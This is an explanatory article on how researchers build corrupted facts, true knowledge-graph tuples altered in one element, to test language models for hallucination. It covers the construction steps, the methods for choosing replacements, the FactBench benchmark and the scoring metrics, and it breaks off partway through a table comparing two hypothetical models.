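# Corrupted facts as tests of hallucination in language models

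## What is a corrupted fact, and what is it used to test?

A corrupted fact is a true statement made false by changing one part of it. Researchers use corrupted facts to test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models sometimes write fluent sentences that are wrong. Since the researchers put the error in, they know exactly where it is and can see whether a model rejects the false sentence, prefers the true version, or goes along with the mistake.

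### Facts as tuples

The facts to be corrupted usually come from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as short structured records. Wikidata, a free and collaboratively edited knowledge graph, held about 788 million of these records in September 2024, according to *SWORD*, a test of language models in eight languages (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026). In the simplest knowledge graphs, each record is a triple of a subject, a relation and an object. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Niu, Li and Lin, 2025) describes a knowledge graph as a directed graph whose nodes are entities and whose labeled edges are relations. Some facts also need a date, and temporal knowledge graphs add a fourth position for it. A factual tuple therefore has the form (s, r, o) or (s, r, o, t). Many papers say "head" and "tail" for subject and object, and "predicate" or "property" for the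 relation.

Take this tuple:

(Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Chemistry, 1911)

It has four elements. Replace the object and leave the other three alone, and the result is a corrupted fact:

(Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Physics, 1911)

As a sentence, this reads "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911." It is grammatical and sounds right, but it is false because Curie won the physics prize in 1903. Without the dates, both tuples would be true, which is a good reason to record the time whenever a fact has one.

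A true sentence and its corrupted version form a matched pair that differs in a single element, so a model that treats them differently must be responding to that element or to something that changed with it, such as how common the words are. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses especially strict pairs. Both sentences are generated from Wikidata triples with one hand-written template per relation, so only the object changes. In one pair, the true object is the United States Army and the false one is the United States Marine Corps, which is the correct military branch for someone else in the data.

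### Wrong about the world, or wrong about the text

Researchers use corrupted facts to test for hallucination, a word that once meant text that strayed from a source, as when a summary adds a detail that the article lacks. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the term widened, as models became more capable, to include output that is wrong about the world. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which conflict with world knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with what the user supplied, such as a document in the prompt.

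An answer can be true but inconsistent with the document it is supposed to draw on. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a prompt containing a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If the user asks where the games took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is true, but it is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

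The corrupted Curie tuple can be used in either kind of test, but the correct answer differs. If the model is asked whether the tuple is true, the correct answer is no. If the task is to turn the tuple into a sentence, the model should write that Curie won the physics prize in 1911, and changing "physics" to "chemistry" counts as a failure. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) uses the second kind of test in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. Models receive triples that contradict common knowledge and have to state them as supplied. In one variation, the prompt warns that some inputs contradict common knowledge on purpose and tells the model to treat every triple as authoritative. The grader checks the output only against the triples.

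With language models, though, corrupted facts are mostly used to test world knowledge. The model is given a sentence and no source to check it against, so it must rely on what it learned in training.

Bang and colleagues would object to calling a failure on such a test a hallucination. They use the word only for output that is inconsistent with the model's input or training data, and treat errors about the world as a separate problem, factuality. Suppose a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names the Tokyo games of 2021 as the latest Summer Olympics. By the end of 2024 that answer is wrong, but it is consistent with the training data. The distinction matters for repairs, since declining to answer when unsure reduces a model's hallucinations without adding to its knowledge. However, it is hard to apply from outside. Anybody can check a fact in Wikidata, but few evaluators can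 inspect a model's training data, and Bang and colleagues themselves have to assume that it includes Wikipedia.

Most work on corrupted facts follows the wider usage. In *KG-FPQ*, for example, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) define factuality hallucination as any text that deviates from real-world knowledge. They partly address the objection by asking a model about the true version of a fact first, and testing the corrupted version only if the model says yes, so that ignorance explains fewer of the later errors. However, a model that says yes to everything will also pass this check.

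### Why the examples have to be false

The main reason for including false statements is to detect a model that calls every statement true. Such a model would score 100% on a thousand true statements, but adding a thousand corrupted ones would lower its score to 50%, the same as guessing at random.

Park and colleagues asked five language models to label statements true or false. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, correctly judged 88.4% of the true statements in Korean and 85.4% in German, which gave no sign of a problem with its Korean. They also tested false statements made by replacing the subject or object of a fact with a plausible alternative. When the subject had changed, the model correctly rejected 55.6% of the false statements in German but only 29.4% in Korean. When the object had changed, it rejected 58.0% in German and 29.8% in Korean. The model almost never failed to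 give a verdict, so it accepted about seven in ten of the false Korean statements. Much of its high score on the true ones therefore probably came from a tendency to answer "true".

The opposite habit exists too. Qwen3-14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accepted only 21.6% of the true Korean statements, and Park and colleagues put its good record at rejecting false ones down to a bias toward "false". The set contains four false statements for every true one, so a model that answered "false" each time would get 80% of it right. A test needs both kinds of statement and a separate score for each. (These are small models, and Llama 3.1 does not officially support Korean. The figures are better evidence about test design than about what the strongest current systems can do.)

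A model can't answer an open question, such as "Where did John Lennon die?", by simply saying yes. But an open question about a true fact only tests recall, and a model that can give the right answer, New York City, may still fail to use it when someone else gets the fact wrong. Zhu and colleagues test for this by turning the corrupted triple (John Lennon, place of death, Liverpool) into the question "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?", which takes the error for granted. Questions of this type, known as false-premise questions, catch models that answer the open question correctly but accept the error in the false one.

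Another reason to use corrupted facts is that they let evaluators choose which facts to test. Evaluators can instead let a model write freely, check each claim, and report the share that is correct, but Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* that this leaves the choice of facts to the model. A model tends to write text it assigns a high probability, so the sample will contain few rare facts. A short biography of Marie Curie, for example, will surely mention her Nobel Prizes but may well omit the title of her doctoral thesis. Two models that write about different things are in effect tested on different questions. Writing less can also protect a model's score, so Bang and colleagues, who do grade free writing, count the supported claims in an answer as well as measuring the proportion that are supported.

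Muhlgay and colleagues start from the facts instead, taking a sentence from a body of text and having a language model produce false variants of it. In one original, a man became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985, and a variant changes the year to 1987. Hardly any model would mention that appointment unprompted, but an evaluator with the matched pair can test every model on it. The drawback of this control is that the errors come from the evaluator and may not look much like the ones models make.

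### From training graph models to testing language models

Researchers were corrupting facts before they used them to test language models. Knowledge graphs have large gaps. Niu and colleagues cite estimates that 75% of the people in Freebase, a large general-purpose graph, have no recorded nationality, and that 60% of those in DBpedia, another such graph, have no recorded birthplace. Researchers therefore build models that learn from the facts in a graph and predict the missing ones. These models face a version of the yes-saying problem. D'Amato, Diliso and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing PyKEEN with Multiple Negative Sampling Solutions for Knowledge Graph Embedding Models* that knowledge graphs contain only positive statements. A model that gave every possible triple the top score would fit such data perfectly.

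In 2013 Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, introduced a model called TransE, which represents every entity and every relation as a vector, that is, a list of numbers. For a true triple with subject *h*, relation *ℓ* and object *t*, the model should learn vectors such that *h* + *ℓ* lands close to *t*. From true triples alone, it could manage this by giving all entities the same vector and all relations the value zero. Every true triple would then fit exactly, and so would every false one. To rule this out, the training procedure draws a "corrupted triplet" for each true one, putting a random entity in place of the subject or the object but never both. It then adjusts the vectors to reduce this quantity:

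$$[\gamma + d(h+\ell,\,t) - d(h'+\ell,\,t')]_+$$

Here *d* is a distance, *h′* and *t′* are the subject and object of the corrupted triplet, and *γ* is a fixed margin. The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The penalty is therefore zero when the corrupted triplet's distance is at least *γ* greater than the true triplet's. *Reasoning With Neural Tensor Networks for Knowledge Base Completion*, published the same year by Socher, Chen and colleagues, uses a score where TransE uses a distance, and trains the model to score a true triplet at least 1 higher than its corrupted version.

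Both papers also used corrupted triples for testing. Bordes and colleagues took a true triple that the model had not trained on, put every entity in the graph in the subject position in turn, and recorded how high the model ranked the correct one. They then did the same for the object. Socher and colleagues used a test more like the present ones. They switched entities in true triples to make a set that was half true and half false, and had the model classify each triple. For example, они could replace Spain in (Pablo Picasso, nationality, Spain) with the United States but not with Van Gogh, because on Freebase they allowed only replacements that already appeared in that position somewhere in the data. Their model classified 90.0% of the Freebase triples correctly, and 86.2% of those from WordNet, a database of word meanings. True-or-false tests on corrupted triples therefore existed in 2013.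 Evaluators later wrote the triples out as sentences and gave them to models that had learned from ordinary text.

Corrupted triples have to meet different requirements in training and in testing. In training, the procedure draws them at random in huge numbers, the training signal marks which of two triples is false, and the model's parameters change in response. Some of these triples are absurdly easy to spot and others are actually true. Poor ones make for a worse model, d'Amato and colleagues report, but no single triple matters much. In a test, the parameters stay fixed, the labels are hidden, and every item affects the score. If a supposedly corrupted fact is actually true, a correct answer is marked wrong. Wording also matters, because a language model has to read a sentence, whereas TransE works with entities and relations directly. An awkward sentence may reveal that the fact was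 corrupted.

### Fact-checkers and image models

Evaluators also use corrupted facts to test fact-checking systems, which decide whether a given piece of evidence supports a claim. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) had to create false claims for such a test because its source of biomedical facts, the BioRED dataset, listed only true relations. The paper follows the procedure of Bordes and colleagues, replacing the object of each triple with another entity of the same type and discarding any result that matches a known true triple. The system being tested can consult the relevant article, so its score depends much more on how well it interprets the article than on what it has memorized.

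For models that read images together with text, the corrupted fact is a false caption. *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026) makes these by replacing exactly one object, attribute or relation in a correct caption. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) uses long captions. A language model inserts ten kinds of errors into them, including wrong numbers, colors, materials and spatial relations, and the task is to locate the errors. These captions are true or false of one particular picture. If the picture shows a red cup and the caption says it is blue, a knowledge graph can't reveal the error, so the model has to check the picture.

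## How is a true fact turned into a fluent false sentence?

Building a set of corrupted facts takes about eight steps, each of which can spoil the set in a different way. Some projects skip a few steps, and others use a language model to do several at once.

1. Select the facts. Most selection rules favor famous entities. Park and colleagues kept a Wikidata triple only if its subject, relation and object had names in all eight of their languages. That left 2.1 million triples, from which they sampled 500. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* counters the bias by dividing subjects into ten bands of fame and sampling from every band. Facts also expire. One of the "true" sentences in that dataset states that Katheryn Elizabeth Hudson, better known as the singer Katy Perry, is married to Russell Edward Brand. The couple divorced in 2012.

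2. Extract the tuples. A knowledge graph supplies them ready-made, but other sources need work. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, a language model turned questions and answers about Czech and Slovak local knowledge into statements, and each statement into one to nine triples. A careless extraction can drop a detail on which the truth depends, such as the date of a prize. The statement must also make sense on its own. *Encyclo-K* (2025), a test made of knowledge statements, therefore bars phrases such as "our country".

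3. Choose the element, and change only that one. In a long sentence, the unchanged part can expose the error. If "chemistry" becomes "physics" in "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911 for discovering two elements", the discovery still points to chemistry. *CECOR* (2026), which builds training data for systems that correct false claims, puts an error into one reasoning step at a time so that several errors do not contradict one another.

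4. Choose the replacement. One that is too remote makes the sentence absurd, and one that is too close may be another name for the right answer.

5. Check that the new tuple is not a known fact. Park and colleagues draw again whenever the altered triple already exists in Wikidata. This catches only the truths that Wikidata contains, and an absent triple may still be true. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* reduces the risk by using relations for which a subject normally has a single object. Even so, its 37 relations include the languages a person speaks and the places a person worked, and plenty of people have several of each.

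6. Write the sentence. A template may produce bad grammar, and a language model may put the true value back.

7. Filter for fluency and falsity. Muhlgay and colleagues automate both checks. Some evaluators also filter for giveaways: *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* drops any triple whose subject and object share a word, because a sentence like "The University of Warsaw is located in Warsaw" answers itself.

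8. Have people check a sample. For *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), researchers read 100 supposedly false sentences and found that 99 were false. (With a sample of that size, the real error rate could still be about 5%.) Park and colleagues had no experts validate their set. They could read only four of its eight languages, two of them at a conversational level, so nobody directly assessed the German, Spanish, Italian or Portuguese sentences.

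Human checkers also disagree with one another. To build *CoDEx*, a set of benchmarks for models that complete knowledge graphs, Safavi and Koutra (2020) labeled candidate triples as true or false by hand. Two outside annotators also labeled 100 of the triples and agreed with Safavi and Koutra 89.5% of the time. In 81% of the disagreements, Safavi and Koutra had labeled the triple true and the annotator had labeled it false. Safavi and Koutra kept only the triples they had labeled false, so their errors mostly excluded false triples rather than letting true ones in.

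### Choosing the replacement

The replacement largely determines how hard the item is. The table shows how six methods might replace the object of (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Chemistry, 1911).

| Source of the replacement | Possible result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any entity in the graph | Marie Curie won Lake Geneva in 1911. | Usually absurd |
| Values seen in the same position | Marie Curie won the Stanley Cup in 1911. | Often absurd for this subject |
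| Entities of the same type | Marie Curie won the Fields Medal in 1911. | Other knowledge may expose it: the medal dates from 1936 |
| Entities linked to the subject | Marie Curie won Warsaw in 1911. | May be the wrong kind of thing |
| Suggestions from a language model | Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911. | No database backs the label |
| The tested model's likely wrong answers | Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911. | Fits one model better than others |

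Graph models can too easily tell that a triple is false when its object was replaced at random. Safavi and Koutra had five of these models classify triples as true or false, using three kinds of false triple. When a random entity replaced the object, the models were right 97% to 99% of the time. When the replacement was drawn from the objects in the graph, with common ones more likely, accuracy fell to 92% to 93%. For the hardest kind, Safavi and Koutra had the models predict the object. They kept predictions that had the right type, ranked in a model's top ten and formed a triple that was not in the graph, then removed the true triples by hand. The remaining triples include (Frédéric Chopin, occupation, conductor) and (Vatican City, member of, UNESCO). Accuracy on this kind was 80% to 84%.

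Part of that last drop results from how the false triples were chosen. They were errors that these same five models had ranked highly, so the models were bound to do poorly on them, though a different kind of system might not.

Absurd statements aren't necessarily easier for language models to reject, either. Park and colleagues compared random replacements with replacements tied to the same relation, and confirmed that the related ones lay closer to the original entities in the graph. In 59 of 80 comparisons, covering five models, eight languages, and both subjects and objects, models did at least as well on the related replacements as on the random ones. In English, for example, Llama 3.1 8B rejected 66.8% of statements with a random object and 76.4% of those with a related one. Park and colleagues suggest that nonsensical statements are so unlike the training data that models respond to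 them erratically. Another possibility is that some of these statements are hard to read as claims, since a language model had to write them from tuples that made little sense.

Drawing the replacement from values seen in the same position rules out the worst nonsense, but not all of it. The resulting sentences in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* include one in which HMCS Windflower, a Canadian warship, "is operated by Kentucky State Fair", and another in which the Indian politician A. Boovaraghamoorthy belongs to the National Socialist German Workers' Party. A model can reject the first sentence with no information about who operated the ship, just by recognizing HMCS as the prefix of a Canadian naval vessel.

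Swapping entities of the same type helps if the types are narrow enough. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* makes such swaps, but its types are as broad as "place" and "date", so it moves the Battle of White Mountain from 1620 to 2013.

Choosing a replacement that is close to the subject in the knowledge graph works better when the evaluator also requires it to be the right type. Warsaw is a neighbor of Marie Curie in the graph because she was born there, but it can't replace the name of a prize in a sentence about what she won. For the fact that Curie was born in Warsaw, the evaluator could choose Paris, a city where she worked, to produce the plausible error "Marie Curie was born in Paris."

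Adding requirements can leave too few candidates. Diliso, Fanizzi and d'Amato (2026), in *PyKEEN-NSX*, measured how often this happens when researchers train graph models. Their software treats each method as a rule that defines a pool of candidates, followed by a draw from that pool, so researchers can check the pool's size before training. On ARCO20, a dataset with a detailed schema, they asked for 40 replacements per triple. The pool was too small for 16% of triples when it held values seen in the same position for the same relation, and for 99% when it held entities linked to the unchanged element by some other relation.

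The usual remedy is to add random entities to the pool, but the strict method then effectively becomes random replacement. A model trained on the linked entities plus random ones scored 0.674 out of 1 at predicting missing entities, while one trained on purely random replacements scored 0.686.

Tests of language models rarely need 40 false versions of a fact, so the shortage is less severe there. Even so, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* discarded a whole relation because it could find false objects for only 758 of the 1,657 subjects. An evaluator who fills such gaps with randomly chosen objects should report how often, because a set described as "closely related" could be mostly random.

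A language model can write a false sentence without a pool of replacement terms. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* instructed models to write a false sentence that seems true and to avoid obvious falsehoods. In one sentence about a man's birthplace, "Scotland" became "Ireland". *Encyclo-K* had DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, produce six kinds of errors, including reversed causes, shifted times and changes of scope. The model also had to explain each error, and a checker can inspect that explanation. The drawback of this method is that the falsehoods reflect the tendencies of the model that wrote them, and until someone checks them, only that model's judgment supports the label.

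The last method in the table looks for the errors that the tested model is already inclined to make. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, devised it for training. They argue that models hallucinate when common facts crowd out rare ones: a model picks up which answers are popular for a relation and pays too little attention to the subject. To find these popular wrong answers, they give the model a subject *s* and a relation *r* and have it complete the sentence by beam search, a procedure that keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step instead of only one. Each answer *o′* consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) $w_1, \dots, w_n$, and its probability is the product of theirs:

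$$P(o' \mid s, r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid s, r, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

The researchers then delete the true answer, rank the remaining answers by probability and keep the top few. When they asked a model what Yungay is the capital of, the correct answer, Yungay Province, came 29th of 50, with a probability of about 5.6 × 10⁻³³. The 28 answers ranked above it are candidates for a corrupted fact.

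In practice, Liu and colleagues simplified this by using one list per category instead of one per fact. They sampled 1,000 questions from each category, found the 20 answers the model gave most often, and drew five of those at random for each training example. This takes much less computing, but the replacement is now a common answer to questions of that kind and may have little to do with the particular subject.

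Evaluators could use the full method to build a test, but they would face two problems. Deleting the listed answer does not delete its synonyms or other true answers, so it becomes more important to check that each new sentence is false. Comparisons between models also become unfair. If model A supplies the replacements, the test contains the mistakes A is most likely to make, so A may score worse than model B even if both have learned the facts equally well. Using each model's own mistakes solves that problem, but then the models are tested on different sentences.

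### Templates or a language model

A program can write the sentence by filling names into a template such as "{h} served in {t}". *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* produced 1,151,844 statements from 37 templates this way. Because no model writes the sentences, none can add a detail or correct the error.

The sentences can be clumsy, though, because names from a database don't always fit the frame. The dataset has people serving "in United States Army" and a film whose original language "is Korean language". The true version of the film sentence has just "Hindi", so the repeated word "language" is a clue that has nothing to do with the film. In another pair, the given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi in one sentence and Angelo in the other, so the spelling is enough to identify the true one.

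Language models write smoother sentences and can handle many languages. Park and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, the names of each fact's three elements and asked for exactly one sentence. This produced 20,000 statements in eight languages. Gemini was also one of the five models they tested, and they warn that writing the statements probably helped its score. A model that writes the true and false sentences separately may also phrase them differently, so that they differ in more than the one changed element. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* reduces this problem by having the model write the true sentence first and then change only the phrase for the object.

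A model may also correct the fact it was supposed to falsify. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* suggests that this is uncommon. Another model rated, from 1 to 5, how faithfully nine models had put triples into words, and sentences from altered triples scored only 0.049 lower than sentences from true ones. Still, Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model, changed the date of the Battle of White Mountain back to 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because Kryl had not yet been born. Each such correction puts a true or muddled sentence into the set with the label "false". Telling the models to treat every triple as authoritative didn't raise the faithfulness scores.

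The output language mattered far more. The smallest models averaged 4.70 for faithfulness in English and 1.43 in Upper Sorbian, which has around 25,000 speakers. A program can catch many of these failures by checking that the replacement appears in the sentence and the original value does not. In languages such as Czech, where names change their endings, the match has to be looser.

### The Curie fact, altered four ways

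Each element of (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Chemistry, 1911) raises problems of its own.

Replacing the subject, Marie Curie, with Ernest Rutherford gives "Ernest Rutherford won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911." This is false because Rutherford won it in 1908. A model can reject the sentence if it has learned either who won in 1911 or when Rutherford won, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it has learned anything about Curie. The evaluator also has to check that the new sentence is false. Marie Curie shared the 1903 physics prize with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel, so replacing her with Becquerel in a sentence about that prize would produce another true statement.

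"Nobel Prize in Physics" is a good replacement for the object because Curie did win it, in another year. The sentence tests whether the model can match each prize to its year. A model that merely associates Curie with the physics prize will probably accept the false sentence.

Relations are harder to alter, because one can imply another. Changing "won" to "was nominated for" in "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911" leaves the sentence true, since nobody wins a Nobel Prize without a nomination. Changing it to "declined" makes the sentence false. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026), which adds errors to knowledge graphs to test how well search systems handle them, replaces relations using a fixed list of opposites, such as winner and loser, parent and child, or director and actor. Swapping director and actor can leave a fact true, because many people have directed films in which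 they also acted. The paper's other method replaces the relation with a vague one such as "related to". This damages a graph but would not make the sentence about Curie false, because she is related to the chemistry prize.

Some relations also have a direction. "Marie Curie is the mother of Irène Joliot-Curie" becomes false if you swap the names, but "Marie Curie married Pierre Curie" stays true. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026), which uses altered image captions, therefore allows a swap only if the relation is asymmetric, which excludes "next to" and "near". Safavi and Koutra found five relations in their data that are mostly symmetric: spouse, sibling, unmarried partner, shared border and diplomatic relations. *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model can tell a relation from its inverse by asking it to choose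 among the relation, its inverse and an unrelated one. Some versions of the test replace the entities with made-up names or masks, so that the model can't rely on what it learned about them in training.

Altering the time is easy when the fact has a single date, because any year other than 1911 makes the Curie sentence false. The size of the shift affects how hard the error is to detect. A model can reject 1890 because the first Nobel Prizes date from 1901, and 1950 because Curie died in 1934, but it can reject 1912 only if it knows the exact year. The best wrong year may be 1903, when she won her other prize. Smaller units make a test harder still. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025), performance at dating events dropped by 27% or more when models had to give the day rather than just the year. A model might know that Curie was born in 1867 and still accept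 6 November as her birthday instead of 7 November.

When a fact holds over a period, changing the date makes the sentence false only if the new date falls outside the whole period. Marie and Pierre Curie were married from 1895 until his death in 1906, so changing "in 1900 they were married" to "in 1903 they were married" leaves the sentence true. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) designed a test around this requirement in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*. They asked 18 language models to tell right dates from wrong ones, and varied how far the wrong date lay from the period and how precisely they stated it. The best model judged every date correctly for only 6% of the facts.

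### FactBench, an early test that altered every element

In *DeFacto*, Gerber, Esteves and colleagues (2015) published FactBench, a benchmark that contains all four kinds of corruption. They made it to test a fact-checking program, also called DeFacto, which searches the web and is not a language model. The program turns a triple into search queries in English, German and French, retrieves pages, looks for text that states the fact, and estimates how trustworthy each page is. A classifier then uses these results to decide whether the triple is true. The program does not look for evidence against the fact.

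FactBench starts with 1,500 true facts from DBpedia and Freebase, 150 for each of ten relations. The relations cover birthplaces, places of death, basketball teams, Nobel Prizes, the founding of software companies, authors of science fiction, marriages between actors, film roles, prime ministers and company acquisitions. Every fact has a year or a period, and three people checked each fact. Half are for training and half for testing. Gerber and colleagues took the top 150 results for each relation, ranked by Freebase's relevance score or by links between Wikipedia pages, so the set is skewed toward famous entities.

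They then altered the facts according to fixed rules and rejected any new triple that was already in the database. For each kind of alteration, they trained a separate classifier and tested it on unseen facts. The table gives results for decision trees, the best type of classifier. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms.

| Altered element | Replacement | Accuracy | F1 |
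|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Random subject of the same relation | 89.7% | 0.897 |
| Object | Random object of the same relation | 90.9% | 0.909 |
| Subject and object | Both drawn as above | 91.0% | 0.910 |
| Relation | Random relation from the full list | 70.8% | 0.687 |
| Subject, relation and object | All three drawn at random | 90.9% | 0.909 |
| Date | Years near the true ones | Not reported | Not reported |
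| Mixture | One-sixth of each set above | 84.9% | 0.849 |

Altered relations were by far the hardest, and none of the other three types of classifier scored above 0.646 on them. This is probably because DeFacto searches the web for the subject and object together. If it searches for Albert Einstein and a place he never visited, it will find little. But if only the relation is wrong, many pages will still mention both the subject and the object.

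Gerber and colleagues also report that the classifier wrongly rejected 3% of true facts and missed 55.3% of false ones. Their text appears to attribute these figures to the mixture, but the 55.3% is almost certainly the share of altered relations that DeFacto missed. With equal numbers of true and false facts, the two error rates give an accuracy of (97 + 44.7) / 2, or about 70.9%, which matches the result for altered relations and is far below the 84.9% for the mixture. The classifier trained on the mixture also recognized only 89.2% of true facts on average across the ten relations, so it wrongly rejected 10.8% of them, not 3%.

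For dates, Gerber and colleagues drew a new year from a normal distribution centered on the true one, with a variance of 5 (a standard deviation of about 2.2 years). If the draws are rounded to whole years, roughly two-thirds of the wrong dates lie within two years of the right one. For periods, they drew a new starting year with a variance of 2 and a new duration with a variance of 5, and required both the start and the end to change. The false period can still overlap heavily with the true one. For example, the Curies' marriage could become 1896–1905, which is wrong as a pair of dates even though they were married throughout those years.

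Altered dates make up a sixth of the mixture, but the paper gives no separate classification result for them. Gerber and colleagues instead asked DeFacto to find the dates of true facts, which is a different task from rejecting wrong dates. When the retrieved text made a correct answer possible, DeFacto found the right year for 76% of facts with a single date, and both the right start and end for 44% of facts with a period.

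The order of difficulty may not carry over to language models. As written, the rule for relations lets the program pick a relation that doesn't fit the subject and object, as in "Albert Einstein was born in the Nobel Prize in Physics". A web search will find thousands of pages that mention both Einstein and the prize, but a language model could reject the sentence without knowing anything about Einstein.

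## How is a model scored on corrupted facts?

An evaluator can use a matched pair in at least five ways: ask the model whether one sentence is true or false, have it choose between the two, compare the probabilities it assigns to them, ask how confident it is in each, or let it answer a question freely and have a judge grade the answer. How many answers a model can get right by guessing depends on the method.

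| Way of asking | What the model does | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Labels one sentence true or false | 50% if half the sentences are true |
| Choice | Picks the true sentence from a matched pair | 50% |
| Probabilities | Gives each version a probability, and the higher one counts as its choice | 50% for a pair, 25% with three false versions |
| Stated confidence | Rates how likely each sentence is to be true | AUROC of 0.5 |
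| Free text | Answers in its own words | Near 0% on an open question, no fixed level on a false-premise question |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn true sentence gets a higher rating than a randomly drawn false one. False-premise questions have no fixed guessing level, because a model that objects to every question would score 100% on a set that contains no questions with true premises.

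A forced choice stops the model from accepting both sentences, but their order can affect which one it picks. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tests models as judges of other models' answers. Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and the stronger MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7%. Evaluators should therefore show each pair in both orders.

Muhlgay and colleagues compare the probabilities a model assigns to the true and corrupted versions of a sentence, which doesn't require asking the model a question. A sentence's probability also depends on its length and how common its words are. Much of that effect cancels out between two versions of one sentence, because they share most of their words, but not between unrelated sentences. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) scored true and false statements in eight languages. In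 English, a sentence's probability alone gave an AUROC of 0.725. Asking the model whether the sentence was true and using the probability of the answer "True" gave 0.618, or 0.744 when divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". The best method in English, at 0.778, compared the sentence's probability after a prompt describing factual statements with its probability after one describing non-factual statements.

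"Stated confidence" can mean either a number that the model writes, such as "80%", or the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) uses one term for both. By either measure, the answer a model rates highest may differ from the one it would write unprompted. On 1,000 trivia questions, the answer that Qwen3-8B was most likely to generate was also the one it rated highest in only 592 cases.

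Free-text answers are the closest to ordinary use, but they need a judge, whose mistakes affect the score. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), language models that judged feedback on school programming exercises recognized over 96% of valid outputs but under 25% of invalid ones. If a judge recognized 96% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, it would accept the other 75% of wrong answers, and a model that is right half the time would score 85.5% (0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 75%). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects such a score using estimates of the judge's two error rates. With this judge, though, the correction would multiply any sampling error in the raw score almost fivefold.

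Judges do much better on short factual answers, especially with a reference to compare against. The judge in *Beyond Questions* (2026) almost never accepted a false fact. Overall accuracy can mislead, though. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports over 99% accuracy for its judge, but for one relation only about 1% of 314,880 answers were correct, so a judge that rejected everything would also have scored about 99% on them. A sample of 135 answers that the judge had accepted despite different wording is better evidence, and 129 of those were correct.

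### Acceptance rates and pair accuracy

For true-or-false verdicts, two rates describe a model's behavior. The true acceptance rate, *H*, is the share of true statements that the model accepts. The false acceptance rate, *F*, is the share of false statements that it accepts. Balanced accuracy is the average of its success on the two kinds:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{H + (1 - F)}{2}$$

Balanced accuracy gives true and false statements equal weight, even if the set contains four false ones for every true one. Pair accuracy is a stricter measure, the share of matched pairs in which the model accepts the true sentence and rejects the corrupted one.

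A model that always answers yes (*H* = 1, *F* = 1) has a balanced accuracy of 50% but a pair accuracy of 0%, because it gets the corrupted member of every pair wrong. A model that answers yes or no at random with equal probability also has a balanced accuracy of 50%, but its pair accuracy is 25%.

Pair accuracy can fall much faster than ordinary accuracy. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models logic problems about who stood in front of whom in a line, wording each problem in two equivalent ways. With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 had a mean accuracy of 73.1%, but it got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. Mean accuracy was higher because it gave half credit for the 32.7% of pairs in which the model got exactly one version right. A model that always said yes would still have got half of the pairs right,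 because both versions had the same correct answer, but it would get no matched pairs of facts right, because their correct answers differ.

Pair accuracy is at least *H* − *F* and at most the smaller of *H* and 1 − *F*. Its exact value depends on whether the errors fall on the same pairs or on different ones.

### Discrimination and bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates how well a model tells true from false from how readily it says yes. Imagine that each sentence gives the model a certain amount of evidence that the sentence is true. True sentences tend to give more, but the two groups overlap. The model accepts any sentence whose evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to models' decisions about when to act, uses the standard formulas:

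$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.95) is about 1.645. Discrimination, *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups. Bias, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. The model tends to reject statements when *c* is positive and to accept them when it is negative.

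Take two hypothetical models:

| | *H* | *F* | Balanced accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 2.03 | −0.63 |
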